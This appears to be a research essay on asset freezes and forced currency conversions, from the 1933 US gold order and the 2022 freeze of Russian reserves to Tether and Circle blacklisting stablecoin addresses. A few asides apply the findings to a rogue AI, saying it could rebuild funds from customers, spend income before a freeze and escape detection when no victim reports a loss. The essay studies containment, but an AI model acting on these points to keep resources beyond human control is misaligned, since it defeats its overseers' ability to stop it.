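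In January 1934 the government raised the official price of gold to $35 an ounce. People who had obeyed the order missed a 69% gain, while those who had disobeyed could collect it if they managed to sell their gold abroad.

Written promises to pay in gold were far easier to cancel. Many American bonds and contracts contained a "gold clause", which entitled the lender to payment in gold or its equivalent. Congress voided these clauses in June 1933, and the Supreme Court let the policy stand by five votes to four in February 1935. In a case about the government's own bonds, the court found that Congress had broken a valid promise, but awarded the bondholder nothing because he had not shown a loss. The government did not have to search any homes, because a gold clause was only useful if the courts would enforce it.

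Critics at the time called the gold policy "completely immoral", according to Federal Reserve History's *Roosevelt's Gold Program*, though economic historians now credit it with speeding recovery from the Depression.

### Argentina, 2001–02

Argentina had fixed its peso at one US dollar since 1991, and many Argentines kept dollar accounts in local banks. During 2001, depositors increasingly feared a devaluation and withdrew about a fifth of all deposits. On 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos or dollars a week and restricted transfers abroad. People could still pay each other by card or cheque, but workers and small traders who relied on cash soon ran short of it. Riots followed later that month, more than 30 people died, and President Fernando de la Rúa resigned.

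His successors abandoned the fixed exchange rate in January 2002 and in February converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.40 to the dollar. By late June a dollar cost about 3.80 pesos. A $10,000 account became 14,000 pesos, worth about $3,700 by then, before an adjustment for inflation. They converted dollar bank loans at only one peso to the dollar, so borrowers gained at the expense of depositors and taxpayers.

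The government converted nearly every dollar still in the banks, because it needed only the banks' own records to do so. But many depositors had already withdrawn their money, and tens of thousands more won court orders releasing theirs, often at the market exchange rate. The Supreme Court ruled against the restrictions, and later against the conversion, before upholding the conversion in 2004. In 2006 it settled on a formula, with interest and inflation adjustments, that gave the remaining depositors roughly what their dollars were then worth in pesos. Re-entry was therefore high, although people who had needed their savings in 2002 had to wait years for them.

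### North Korea, November 2009

North Korea had no independent courts or free press that could obstruct a forced conversion. On 30 November 2009 it gave people about a week to exchange old won for new at 100 to 1. According to reports reaching South Korea, each household could exchange at most 100,000 old won, worth roughly $30 to $40 on the black market. The government appeared to be targeting traders, who had built up savings in private markets it distrusted. After protests, officials raised the limit.

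The conversion wiped out large hoards of won. But the state reportedly kept paying the same nominal wages in the new currency, which raised their official purchasing power about 100-fold without increasing the supply of rice. Prices soared. The government banned the use of foreign money and shut markets, and food became harder to find. By February it had let the markets reopen, and the prime minister had reportedly apologised.

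Traders who held Chinese yuan or US dollars kept their savings, and many other people then moved into those currencies. The conversion most hurt people who had saved in won.

### Does it take control of the territory?

Belgium and West Germany suggest that a conversion may work best where the authorities already control the territory. Both had armies in the country, strict controls on foreign exchange and a population dependent on ration cards. The cards were especially useful because almost everyone needed one to eat, so officials had a ready-made list of residents and a way to stop people collecting the allowance twice.

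Controlled borders helped too. When the western zones of Germany cancelled the Reichsmark, it briefly remained valid in the Soviet zone. Sudrow writes that the Soviet authorities feared a flood of worthless western notes and imposed strict checks. They converted their own currency within days, at first by sticking coupons onto the old notes.

North Korea controlled its territory more tightly than any of the other governments, but its conversion was a disaster. Its police could make the old won worthless but could not make people want the new ones. West Germans had already been unable to buy most things with their old currency, and the new one brought hoarded goods back into the shops. North Koreans had no such reason to trust the new won, and yuan were available across the Chinese border.

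Preparation also seems to have mattered, though it does not require an occupying army. Denmark's central bank secretly printed new notes from 1943, under German occupation, and the government issued them in July 1945. Tribe says a main aim was to take a census of people's assets and penalise those who had profited from the occupation. The Danish money supply fell by less than 15%, so a state can use a conversion to find suspect money without taking most of everyone else's.

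These cases are too few and too different to isolate the effect of territorial control. Such control clearly helps a state make people declare what they hold, but a conversion affects only the money the state issues and the accounts its banks keep. Gutt could order Belgians to declare their dollars, but he could not cancel them, and a holder with savings in five currencies would have lost only the francs.

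## How well do sanctions freeze the reserves of a state?

A government that cannot cancel another government's reserves may still be able to stop it from spending them, because countries keep much of their reserves in each other's financial institutions. In 2022 Western governments blocked nearly half of Russia's reserves within four days. The freeze is still in place, but Russia has continued its war in Ukraine.

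### Why a bookkeeping entry is enough

A central bank keeps foreign reserves so that the country can pay for imports, repay foreign debts and support its currency in a crisis. Some of the reserves are deposits at other central banks and large commercial banks. Much of the rest is in foreign government bonds, which securities depositories hold as electronic records. Many central banks also own gold, and some keep all of it at home.

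Euroclear, a company in Brussels, is one of the largest depositories and holds more than €38 trillion of securities. *The Euroclear Saga* (Balliauw, 2026) recounts an interview in which Lieve Mostrey, Euroclear's chief executive at the time, described the company as the notary or accountant of the financial markets. Euroclear makes sure that the buyer of a bond receives the bond and the seller receives the money.

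Suppose Russia's central bank, the Bank of Russia, owns a French government bond worth €1 billion. Euroclear records the bond in an account for the Bank. To sell it, the Bank instructs Euroclear, which moves the bond to the buyer's account and credits the Bank with the cash. If the Bank waits until the bond matures, the French treasury pays Euroclear, which again credits the Bank.

To freeze a bond held by the Bank of Russia, Euroclear stops carrying out the Bank's instructions. The entry stays in Euroclear's books, but the Bank can no longer sell the bond or spend the proceeds. Gold in a Moscow vault can't be frozen this way because no foreign bookkeeper is involved.

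### Four days in February 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February 2022. On Saturday the leaders of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the European Commission announced that they would stop the Bank of Russia from using its reserves. The American and EU legal orders followed on Monday 28 February, four days after the invasion and about two after the announcement. The markets were closed for the weekend, so the Bank had little chance to sell anything between the announcement and the orders.

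*Confiscation of immobilised Russian sovereign assets*, a European Parliament briefing by Caprile, Peters and Melo Almeida, puts these assets at about €210 billion in the EU and €260 billion in the EU and the other G7 countries together. The worldwide total may be close to €300 billion. The briefing attributes the uncertainty to a lack of consistent official information. Estimates of Euroclear's share range from €185 billion to €193 billion.

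Russia had reported total reserves of $643 billion on 18 February. A euro was then worth about $1.12, so

reach = (€260 billion × 1.12) ÷ $643 billion = 45%.

The higher worldwide estimate would raise the frozen share of Russia's reserves to about 52%. Under either estimate, most of the frozen reserves were at Euroclear, a single company in Brussels that held about a third of Russia's total.

Russia seems to have moved hardly any money out of reach in those four days. It had massed troops for months and could have moved its money long before. Balliauw calls its failure to do so a mystery and suggests that Moscow expected a short war and a lukewarm Western response. Moving the money would also have been difficult. Few markets outside the G7 are large enough to absorb $300 billion, and selling that many Western bonds at once would have signaled that something was coming.

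### What Russia had put out of reach

Russia had been preparing for sanctions since it annexed Crimea in 2014, and it sold most of its American government bonds after new US sanctions in 2018. Dollars made up more than 40% of its reserves in 2017. The Bank of Russia reported that by 1 January 2022 the dollar share had fallen to 11%, while euros made up 34%, gold 21.5% and Chinese yuan 17%. The rest was mainly in pounds, yen and Canadian dollars.

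Russia had moved much of its reserves into the currencies of America's allies. This would have protected the money quite well against the United States acting alone, but the allies joined the freeze. About 61% of the reserves were in currencies issued by countries that took part, while those countries are known to have blocked 45% of the reserves. The difference is probably due in part to euro deposits held in banks outside the EU.

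Russia's gold and yuan were safer because Russia stored the gold at home and China did not join the freeze. The gold weighed about 2,300 tonnes and was worth roughly $130 billion. Both assets were less useful than the frozen reserves, since Western buyers soon refused Russian gold and yuan were good mainly for buying from China. Some banks in countries outside the coalition also came under pressure and grew wary of Russian payments.

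Freezing a state's reserves does not stop it from earning more. Russia's largest source of money in 2022 was new income. Europe kept buying Russian oil and gas at very high prices, and Russia's surplus on trade and other current payments with the rest of the world came to about $230 billion that year, nearly four fifths of what the G7 and the EU had frozen. An AI with paying customers could rebuild its funds in the same way unless someone also stopped the customers from paying.

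### What happened to the rouble, the banks and the budget

On the Monday when the legal orders were issued, the rouble fell from about 83 to the dollar to more than 100, and it fell further over the next week. The Bank of Russia could not sell its frozen euros and dollars to support the rouble, so it raised its main interest rate from 9.5% to 20%, and the government made exporters sell 80% of their foreign earnings for roubles. People queued at cash machines, but the Bank issues roubles, so it could lend the commercial banks as many as they needed.

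Russians with savings in dollars or euros did worse. From 9 March, they could each withdraw at most $10,000 in foreign cash from existing accounts and had to take anything above that in roubles. Inflation reached nearly 18% in April.

The rouble returned to its pre-invasion level by April and reached its strongest rate in seven years by the end of June. The recovery is weak evidence that the economy was healthy, since exporters had to buy roubles and Russians had fewer foreign goods to spend them on. But it suggests that a country with a large trade surplus can defend its currency without most of its reserves. Nobody can cleanly separate the freeze's effect from that of other sanctions, because Western governments cut several Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment messaging system in the same weeks.

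The freeze hurt the war budget much less. Russia pays its soldiers and most of its arms factories in roubles, which it can raise from taxes and borrowing at home. The economy shrank by only about 1% in 2022 and then grew strongly. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) attributes much of that growth to military spending, and adds that growth weakened markedly in 2025 under high inflation and interest rates.

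By then the money would have helped Russia, because oil prices had fallen and its budget was under strain. The Council expected Russia to spend any additional funds on the war. The freeze may therefore have mattered more in its fourth year than in its first, when Russia was earning a lot from energy. It is impossible to know how much harder Russia would have fought with another €260 billion.

### Who gets the interest

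The bonds kept maturing after the freeze, and Caprile and colleagues report that up to 90% of the original securities have turned into cash, which Euroclear places with the Belgian central bank. Balliauw puts the interest at about €5 billion a year, or roughly 2.7% of the €185 billion.

None of this extra revenue goes to Russia. Under the EU's rules, it does not belong to the Bank of Russia, and Euroclear need not hand it over even if the freeze ends. Since 2024 nearly all of it has gone to help Ukraine, with 10% held back as a buffer against lawsuits and a small amount kept for costs. The G7 countries used the expected revenue to back $50 billion in loans to Ukraine.

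Russia therefore keeps its claim to the principal but loses the return on it, and inflation reduces what the principal will buy. Over many years, such a freeze takes a good deal of value from the owner without anyone confiscating the asset.

### Making the freeze permanent

Until December 2025, all 27 EU members had to agree to renew the sanctions every six months, so a single government could have released the Bank of Russia's assets by voting no. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that this worried governments that wanted to borrow against the assets. On 12 December the Council adopted a regulation by majority vote, using an emergency clause in the EU treaty for economic difficulties. The regulation prohibits any transfer of the assets and has no fixed end date.

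The Council said the ban should end once Russia has stopped the war, has paid enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic consequences for the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU economy. Lifting the ban would take a new Council decision, so a government that wants to end the freeze now has to gather support from others. Previously, it could end the freeze by refusing its consent.

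### Why the EU did not take the money

Ukraine needed cash for 2026, and in September 2025 German chancellor Friedrich Merz proposed lending it €140 billion from the Russian assets. The European Commission called this a "reparations loan". The EU would fund the loan with the cash held at Euroclear, Russia would keep its legal claim to that cash, and Ukraine would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations.

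Belgium objected that it would carry most of the risk. If the sanctions ended or a court ruled for Russia, Euroclear might have to pay the Bank of Russia money that Euroclear no longer had. Balliauw reports that Belgian officials especially feared a 1989 investment treaty with the Soviet Union, which could let Russia take the dispute to arbitration. Prime Minister Bart De Wever asked the other governments for unlimited guarantees and pointed out that some of them held frozen Russian assets too.

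By the night of the summit on 18 December, the Commission had accepted most of Belgium's demands, including a "full and uncapped guarantee". Italy withdrew its support over that wording because Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni did not believe her parliament would approve an unlimited guarantee. Emmanuel Macron of France then sided with the opponents. Within hours, the leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion themselves and lend it to Ukraine.

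Balliauw thinks the EU should have borrowed from the beginning and credits Belgium with testing a plan that had weak legal foundations. He worked with Belgian sources and is noticeably sympathetic to their case. Supporters of the plan considered it only fair that Russia should pay for the damage, whereas borrowing leaves EU taxpayers exposed. Borrowing was also open to vetoes. Hungary held up the loan in 2026 and gave way only in April, after Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had lost an election.

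The €90 billion is running short. Debate resumed in September over the Russian money in Belgium and whether an EU custodian might overcome Belgian objections, according to Euronews' *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* (2026). In October President Volodymyr Zelensky asked for another €70 billion for 2027. De Wever told the Belgian parliament on 21 October that he was certain the Commission would not propose using the assets, according to The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026). He could not rule out an attempt by other governments, and the Dutch prime minister had said on radio that he wanted to take the money.

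American negotiators proposed on 9 October that Europe unfreeze some of the assets as part of a peace agreement. One option was to place them under a structure that Washington controlled. Meduza's *FT* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, reports that the Europeans refused and ruled out returning any of the money to Moscow. The coalition, which formed in two days in 2022, has not released the assets, but its members no longer agree on the purpose of the freeze.

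### Freezing and confiscating under international law

International law strongly protects a state's property from other states, and central bank reserves are among the best protected. Governments can still take "countermeasures", which are normally illegal acts that a state may use to make a wrongdoer stop or pay compensation. Countermeasures are meant to be temporary and reversible, and a freeze fits that description fairly easily.

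Confiscation is much harder to justify in this way. Its supporters argue that Russia already owes Ukraine compensation and that taking the reserves would make it meet that duty. The main replies, which Caprile and colleagues set out, are that expropriation is neither temporary nor reversible, and that it is disputed whether states Russia has not attacked may take countermeasures on Ukraine's behalf. Some supporters rely on collective self-defence instead, but that might imply that the confiscating countries were at war with Russia.

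Several compromises would delay or disguise the choice. An international commission could award damages to Ukraine and pay them from the assets, or governments could move the cash to a separate account without changing its owner. Euroclear's management considers even that transfer equivalent to expropriation.

Confiscating Russia's reserves is a way of collecting a debt only if Russia's debt to Ukraine can be set against Russia's claim on Euroclear without Russia's agreement or a ruling from a tribunal with authority over both. Otherwise, a government that takes the money is ignoring immunity, and others may later do the same to it.

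Even the permanent freeze has critics among legal scholars who do not side with Russia. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the Council used an economic clause for what is mainly foreign policy, where the treaties require unanimity. The Council defends its choice in the regulation itself, which describes at length the damage a better-funded Russia could do to the EU economy.

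### The court cases

The Bank of Russia first sued Euroclear in Russia, in a Moscow court in December 2025. On 15 May 2026 the Moscow Arbitration Court awarded it the full amount, about 18.2 trillion roubles (nearly €200 billion). The hearing was closed, and Interfax's *Court upholds Central Bank of Russia's claim for 200 bln euros* (2026) quotes one of Euroclear's lawyers as saying that the court had clearly violated Euroclear's right to fair litigation. An appeals court rejected Euroclear's challenge in July, according to Meduza's *Moscow appeals court upholds 18.17-trillion-ruble order against Euroclear*, which cites the Russian state agency TASS.

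The Moscow judgment cannot unlock the account in Brussels, but a court elsewhere might enforce it against property Euroclear holds outside Europe. The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026) reports that the company sued the Bank of Russia in Brussels in June, arguing that only Belgian courts have authority over the dispute. A country that enforced the Moscow judgment would be an unusually damaging holdout, because it would make Euroclear pay for obeying the freeze.

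In July the EU adopted further rules against Russian court decisions of this kind. The Bank of Russia challenged them on 15 September, saying they were meant to stop it from enforcing the Moscow judgment, according to *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The more important case is at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, where the Bank of Russia is seeking to annul the December 2025 regulation. According to O'Kane (2026), *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, the Bank argues that the regulation breaches its property rights, its access to justice and its sovereign immunity, and that the Council needed a unanimous vote. The last argument is close to the legal scholars' argument.

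In early October the court let 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief join the case on the Council's side, over the Bank's objections. It did not let Hulley Enterprises and Veteran Petroleum join, according to *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. Both companies, former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, have spent years trying to collect damages from Russia, so they have their own interest in its frozen property.

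The Bank has also sued over the €90 billion loan. Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets* explains that the loan regulation, from February 2026, reserves the EU's right to draw on the frozen assets to service the debt until Ukraine receives reparations. Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026) reports that in September the General Court dismissed a separate Hungarian case against using revenue from the assets to help Ukraine, ruling that it lacked jurisdiction over foreign policy decisions. That reasoning may not protect the December regulation, which the Council deliberately based on economic powers.

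### Iran, 1979–81

On 14 November 1979, ten days after militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran, President Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian government's assets under US control. He acted within hours of hearing that Iran planned to withdraw its deposits from American banks. The order caught about $12 billion, nearly half of it at the banks' foreign branches, but not the money Iran held at European and Japanese banks or its new oil income. Because Carter had not given the frozen money away, he could use it to bargain, and the two governments settled in January 1981. Iran released the 52 remaining hostages, and the United States moved about $8 billion into an escrow account at the Bank of England. About $3.7 billion of that repaid Iran's bank loans and $1.4 billion stayed in reserve for disputed debts, so Iran immediately received only about $2.9 billion.

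### Libya, 2011

President Barack Obama froze Libyan state assets on 25 February 2011, about ten days after protests against Muammar Gaddafi began. Within days, American institutions had blocked around $30 billion. The UN Security Council extended the freeze to Libya's central bank and sovereign wealth fund on 17 March, and the assets frozen worldwide came to roughly $150 billion or more, most of the country's foreign wealth. Gaddafi still had 144 tonnes of gold in Libya, and the central bank later said that his government had sold about a fifth of it to pay salaries. Rebels with NATO air support killed Gaddafi in October, and the UN released the central bank's assets in December. It kept the wealth fund frozen to protect the money during Libya's political turmoil, and tens of billions of dollars are still blocked. However, Belgium allowed interest on frozen Libyan money at Euroclear to be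 paid out until 2017, which UN experts later judged a breach of the sanctions.

### Afghanistan, 2021

The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, and the United States blocked Afghanistan's reserves almost immediately. The central bank had about $9 billion, of which $7 billion was at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so the United States alone could reach about 78% of the reserves. European banks blocked much of the rest. Almost none of the money reached the Taliban or Afghan banks, which depended on regular shipments of dollar notes. Depositors could withdraw only $200 a week at first. The economy shrank by about a fifth that year, mostly because foreign aid stopped at the same time, and more than half the population faced acute hunger. In 2022 President Joe Biden set aside half of the $7 billion for Afghanistan in a fund based in Switzerland, and left the other half in New York while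 families of victims of the September 11 attacks tried to claim it. A federal judge ruled against the families in 2023, partly because the United States had never recognised the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, so the central bank's money could not be treated as the Taliban's. By 2024 the Swiss fund had earned interest but paid out nothing to help the Afghan economy.

Together with Russia, these cases suggest that a freeze is the fastest and most complete way to stop someone using an asset, provided that the owner is known and the custodians agree. All four targets held their money openly in accounts under their own names, so nobody had to work out which accounts to freeze. Investigators looking for a rogue AI's money could not count on that.

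### Do freezes drive reserves elsewhere?

Each freeze also gives other governments a reason to hold reserves that sanctions can't freeze. If enough of them do so, the next freeze will cover fewer assets. The European Central Bank has warned that weakening the protection of foreign assets could damage the euro's credibility and discourage central banks from holding it.

There is little sign that the freeze has led central banks to move away from G7 currencies. Caprile and colleagues cite a finding by the Kyiv School of Economics Institute that it caused no structural shift, and report that the euro's share of global reserves has stayed at about 20%. The institute is Ukrainian and has an obvious interest in the answer, but the euro's share is easy to check. The dollar's share has continued to fall slowly, as it has since about 2000.

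Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their pace in the previous decade. Fear of sanctions was probably one reason, though inflation and worries about American policy could explain some of the buying. Statistics on currency shares often leave out gold, so they can look stable even while a central bank shifts part of its reserves into gold in its own vault.

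All of this evidence comes from freezes, and a central bank that tolerates the risk of a temporary block might react very differently to the risk of permanent loss. Nobody knows how large that reaction would be, because no group of major economies has confiscated reserves on anything like the scale of the Russian assets. Some supporters of confiscation still use the evidence from freezes to argue that taking those assets would also be safe.

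Governments that want to move their reserves out of Western currencies also have few good alternatives. Gold pays no interest and is slow to spend in large amounts. Yuan reserves depend on China's willingness to honour them, so a government that switches to yuan still risks a freeze, by China rather than the West.

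## How much do stablecoin issuers catch when they freeze an address?

Unlike Euroclear, stablecoin issuers see only addresses without names, so someone has to link an address to a theft or a sanctioned group before the issuer has a reason to freeze it. Tether, the largest issuer, has frozen more than 11,000 addresses. On the Tron blockchain, even the addresses Tether froze within a week of their first payment had already sent on 72% of the money they had received.

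### Freezing, destroying and reissuing

A smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, records who owns a stablecoin. The contract for Tether's coin, USDT, includes a blacklist. To freeze an address, Tether signs an order adding it to the list, and from the next block the contract rejects any attempt to send USDT from that address. The holder can still see the balance and move any other coins kept there.

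Tether can then send another order that destroys the frozen balance. This cancels its debt to the holder but leaves the reserves behind the coins untouched, so Tether can issue the same number of new coins to the police or to a victim. Destroying and reissuing the coins turns the freeze into a confiscation. The blockchain security firm BlockSec reports that a verified police request is enough for a freeze, but that destroying and reissuing typically requires a court order.

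An issuer can destroy a balance long after freezing it. On 18 June 2025 Tether destroyed just under $196 million at eight addresses in 24 seconds, according to *The Tether Freeze Regime*, an investigation by the blockchain data company Bitquery. Tether had frozen the largest of those balances, $87 million, in November 2023.

The contract accepts orders from just one owner, and Bitquery describes both powers as resting on a single key. But several Tether officials have to approve each order before it goes out, according to *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, a report by the cryptocurrency-tracing firm AMLBot. Requiring several approvals protects holders from a single dishonest or careless employee, but it also takes time. AMLBot estimates that about $78 million has escaped since 2017 while freezes were waiting for approval.

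### Tether acts on request, Circle waits for an order

Tether's terms allow it to freeze coins whenever it considers this "prudent". AMLBot reports that Tether works with more than 275 law enforcement agencies in 59 jurisdictions and often acts before any court has ruled. Circle, which issues USDC, is much more reluctant. Its policy gives only two grounds for blocking an address: a threat to the security of its coins, such as a stolen company key, and a legal order from an authority with jurisdiction over Circle.

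In October 2025, frozen addresses on Ethereum held about $1.54 billion in USDT and $109 million in USDC, by AMLBot's count. That is about 14 times as much USDT as USDC, although only about twice as much USDT circulates on Ethereum. The issuers' different freezing policies probably explain a good deal of the gap, though criminals may also prefer USDT.

In April 2026, thieves took about $280 million from Drift, a trading platform. The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover* (2026) reports that the blockchain investigator ZachXBT criticised Circle for failing to freeze roughly $230 million in USDC linked to the theft. Circle replied in *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) that it freezes coins only when the law compels it to, which it said protects every holder from arbitrary or political interference. It accepted that the tools for acting faster already exist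 and asked lawmakers for rules authorising their use.

The law may not have been the only obstacle. CryptoSlate's *Circle's USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* points out that Circle's USDC user terms let it block addresses that it decides, in its sole discretion, may be tied to illegal activity.

Circle has also been slower to return stolen money. *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes a case in Wisconsin. In August 2025 a court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 USDC stolen from a man in a romance scam, and Circle did so immediately. In December a judge ordered it to cancel those coins and issue new ones to the sheriff. Circle said it had no technical means to do this, and prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanour.

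New York prosecutors suspect a financial motive, since Circle keeps earning interest on the reserves behind frozen coins. A tracing expert told ICIJ that Circle could simply update its code. Circle has since told the Wisconsin court that it and federal prosecutors have broadly agreed on a workaround, under which it would permanently freeze the stolen coins and issue new ones to victims.

### What had left before the freeze

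Bitquery collected records of every freeze of USDT on Ethereum and Tron from the first in November 2017 to 12 August 2026. It found 11,085 freezes of 11,045 addresses, because Tether froze a few addresses more than once. The addresses held $5.85 billion when Tether froze them, and Tether later destroyed $1.43 billion of that money.

Blockchains do not store past balances, so Bitquery calculated each address's balance at the time of the freeze from every earlier USDT transfer in and out. The contract publishes the exact amount whenever Tether destroys a balance, and Bitquery's figures matched to the cent in about 99% of 2,288 such cases. The overall count also looks sound, since Bitquery found 9,742 addresses still frozen in August and BlockSec had counted 9,597 in July.

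Bitquery then grouped the addresses by how long each had been in use before Tether froze it. For each group, it calculated the share of all the money received that had left before the freeze.

| Time from first funds received to freeze | Left before the freeze, Ethereum | Left before the freeze, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
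| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

Bitquery concludes that Tether's success depends almost entirely on how quickly it acts. The table shows that much more money had left addresses that had been open longer. But in the two middle groups on Ethereum, addresses frozen after several months had lost no more than those frozen after two or three weeks.

Bitquery also measures time from the first payment an address receives, which may be years before anyone suspects the address. And it counts all spending as escape, including rent and wages. Suppose a shop receives $100,000 a month and spends each month's takings during the following month. If Tether freezes its address after one month, nothing has left. After a year the shop has received $1.2 million and still holds $100,000, so Bitquery would count 92% as escaped, although the owner never tried to hide anything. Some of the rise in the table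 comes from ordinary spending adding up in this way.

The groups may differ in other ways too. An address that Tether freezes within days has often just received the proceeds of a reported theft, while one frozen after a year may have turned up at the end of a long investigation. We therefore cannot use the table to estimate how much more Tether would have caught by freezing the same addresses sooner.

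Tether may still catch money after it leaves an address. Bitquery traced the money that left the quickly frozen addresses and found that $629 million went to addresses that Tether also froze later, 2.4 times as much as went to all the exchanges Bitquery could identify. Some of this money was probably still there when Tether froze those later addresses, though some will have moved on.

Individual addresses also differed widely, which the totals don't show. The median frozen address on Ethereum had sent nothing out. Ten addresses received 29% of all the money, and each passed on more than 97% of what it received. Freezing works well against someone who stores money at an address but badly against someone who uses the address to make payments, which would include an AI that spent its income as it arrived.

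### Addresses that were already empty

*Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines freezes of USDT and USDC on Ethereum up to August 2025. Its sample of 1,990 USDT and 123 USDC addresses excludes addresses that the issuers later released, shared services such as exchange deposit addresses, and addresses that had never held the coin.

At least 7.3% of the USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses were empty when the freeze took effect. About 20% and 24%, respectively, held less than $1,000, including the empty ones. The USDC figures are based on few cases, since only 23 addresses were empty.

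BlockSec found a higher share for USDT in 2025, when 33.7% of newly frozen addresses on Ethereum and Tron held nothing. It did not filter its sample the way Wu and colleagues did, and it included Tron, where money moves faster. An empty address does not always mean that the freeze failed, because Tether also freezes addresses that criminals have finished with to prevent their reuse, according to BlockSec.

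Wu and colleagues concentrate on the risk that a transfer out of the address takes effect before the freeze, which has to queue like any other transaction. But they found only nine cases in which money left during the last four minutes before a freeze. The median amount was $3.8 million, and the total was $26 million, or only about 1.5% of the USDT that left over the whole 88 days before the freeze. About $1.55 billion in USDT left between roughly one day and 88 days before the freeze.

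The researchers suggest that targets moved this money early because they sensed the risk, and many probably did. However, they count any outflow of at least $1,000 and at least 10% of the available balance as evasion, which would also include many ordinary payments.

### Finding an address takes longer than freezing it

Issuers might catch little because they are slow to carry out freezes, or because nobody identifies the right addresses in time. One way to separate these explanations is to look at what happens when a government publishes a list of addresses, as OFAC, the US sanctions office, has done since 2018.

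Bitquery reports that Tether had frozen every listed address, 80 out of 80 on Ethereum and 100 out of 100 on Tron. By contrast, *Onchain enforcement* (Monteoliva, 2025), an article by the chief executive of the analytics firm Range, found that issuers had frozen 36% of listed addresses (32 out of 88).

The results differ partly because Monteoliva published in December 2025, before OFAC listed well over 100 more Tron addresses, which Tether froze. He also counted Tether and Circle together, crediting each with 16 freezes, while Bitquery looked only at Tether.

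Both figures also have problems. Bitquery says that 180 of the frozen addresses it counted appear on OFAC's list, and it gives the same number as the list's total. If Bitquery started with the frozen addresses and checked which were listed, the result could only have been 100%. It also attributes 131 Tron addresses to a single group, which is more than the Tron total of 100.

Monteoliva's count of 16 for Tether looks too low. Wu and colleagues had already found 26 listed USDT addresses that Tether had frozen on Ethereum alone by August 2025. In 2022 Tether refused to freeze addresses just because OFAC had listed them, but Tether (2023) announced that it would freeze all listed addresses, old and new. Blockworks' *16 months later, Tether finally bends to OFAC* (2023) reported that Tether then froze 161 wallets. Tether's actual rate by late 2025 was probably much higher than 36%, though Bitquery's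 figure of 100% remains unproven.

The evidence on speed is clearer. OFAC listed a group of Tron wallets linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, on 1 July 2026. Le (2026) reports in *Tether Freezes 131 TRON Wallets After ISIS-K Sanctions Update* that Tether had frozen 131 of them by 3 July. Monteoliva likewise found that issuers usually froze listed addresses within a week, and often within a day. But the ISIS-K wallets had been sending and receiving money since 2023, more than two years before the freeze.

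Thefts can produce even faster freezes because the victim raises the alarm. On 29 October 2026, thieves believed to be linked to North Korea stole about $6.4 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Tether froze about $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million, according to *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026). *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they responded within an hour of the alarm.

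Binance said about $3 billion was frozen in all, including smaller sums blocked by other issuers and by the operators of one blockchain network. That is a little under half of what the thieves took. Some of the rest was probably in coins such as bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer. Calculating what share of the stablecoins escaped freezing would require knowing how much of the stolen money was in USDT and USDC.

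Circle could act as quickly as Tether this time because it was working with law enforcement. The US Justice Department now wants to confiscate $1.17 billion in frozen USDC across 18 blockchains, according to *Circle Could Mint $1.17B in USDC After Binance Hack* (2026). Circle cannot move the original coins but could issue replacements.

How much issuers catch therefore seems to depend much more on detecting the funds than on carrying out the freeze. AMLBot says $78 million escaped while Tether was approving freezes, which is little more than 1% of what Tether's frozen addresses held. Circle's response to the Drift theft was limited instead by its view that it lacked the authority to act, even though the theft was public within hours.

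Issuers are not obviously getting better at finding addresses early. In 2026 only about a fifth of Tether's freezes came within a week of an address's first payment, and on Ethereum the share was lower than in 2023. A rogue AI could be harder to find than a thief, because if it earned its money from satisfied customers, nobody would have a loss to report.

### Wrongful freezes

By August 2026, Tether had released 1,303 of the frozen addresses, or about 12%. Those addresses held $751 million when Tether froze them. The median wait for release was 386 days on Ethereum and 49 days on Tron. Bitquery found no published way to appeal a freeze.

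BlockSec gives a much shorter median of 18 days, but it counted only addresses that Tether both froze and released during 2025, which excludes anyone who waited more than a year.

Bitquery thinks the released addresses were frozen by mistake. Only four of them had ever carried a label linking them to crime, a rate 12 to 19 times lower than among addresses still frozen. This is some evidence for Bitquery's view, but about 95% of the addresses still frozen have no such label either. Some of the freezes may also have been justified. Monteoliva suggests that Tether unfreezes some addresses when police drop a case or are ready to seize the money.

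The number of releases could also understate the number of mistaken freezes, because some innocent holders may never get their money back. Nearly 1,500 frozen addresses held less than $1,000, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover that amount. Someone can be blacklisted for selling goods or coins to a stranger who pays with stolen USDT.

Other people lose money by paying an address that Tether has already frozen. The USDT contract still lets a frozen address receive coins, and an ordinary wallet shows the payment going through. By August 2026, such addresses had received $918 million after they were frozen. Some of it may have come from the targets' own associates, in which case the freezes caught more than they seemed to. Circle's contract prevents this by blocking payments both to and from a frozen address.

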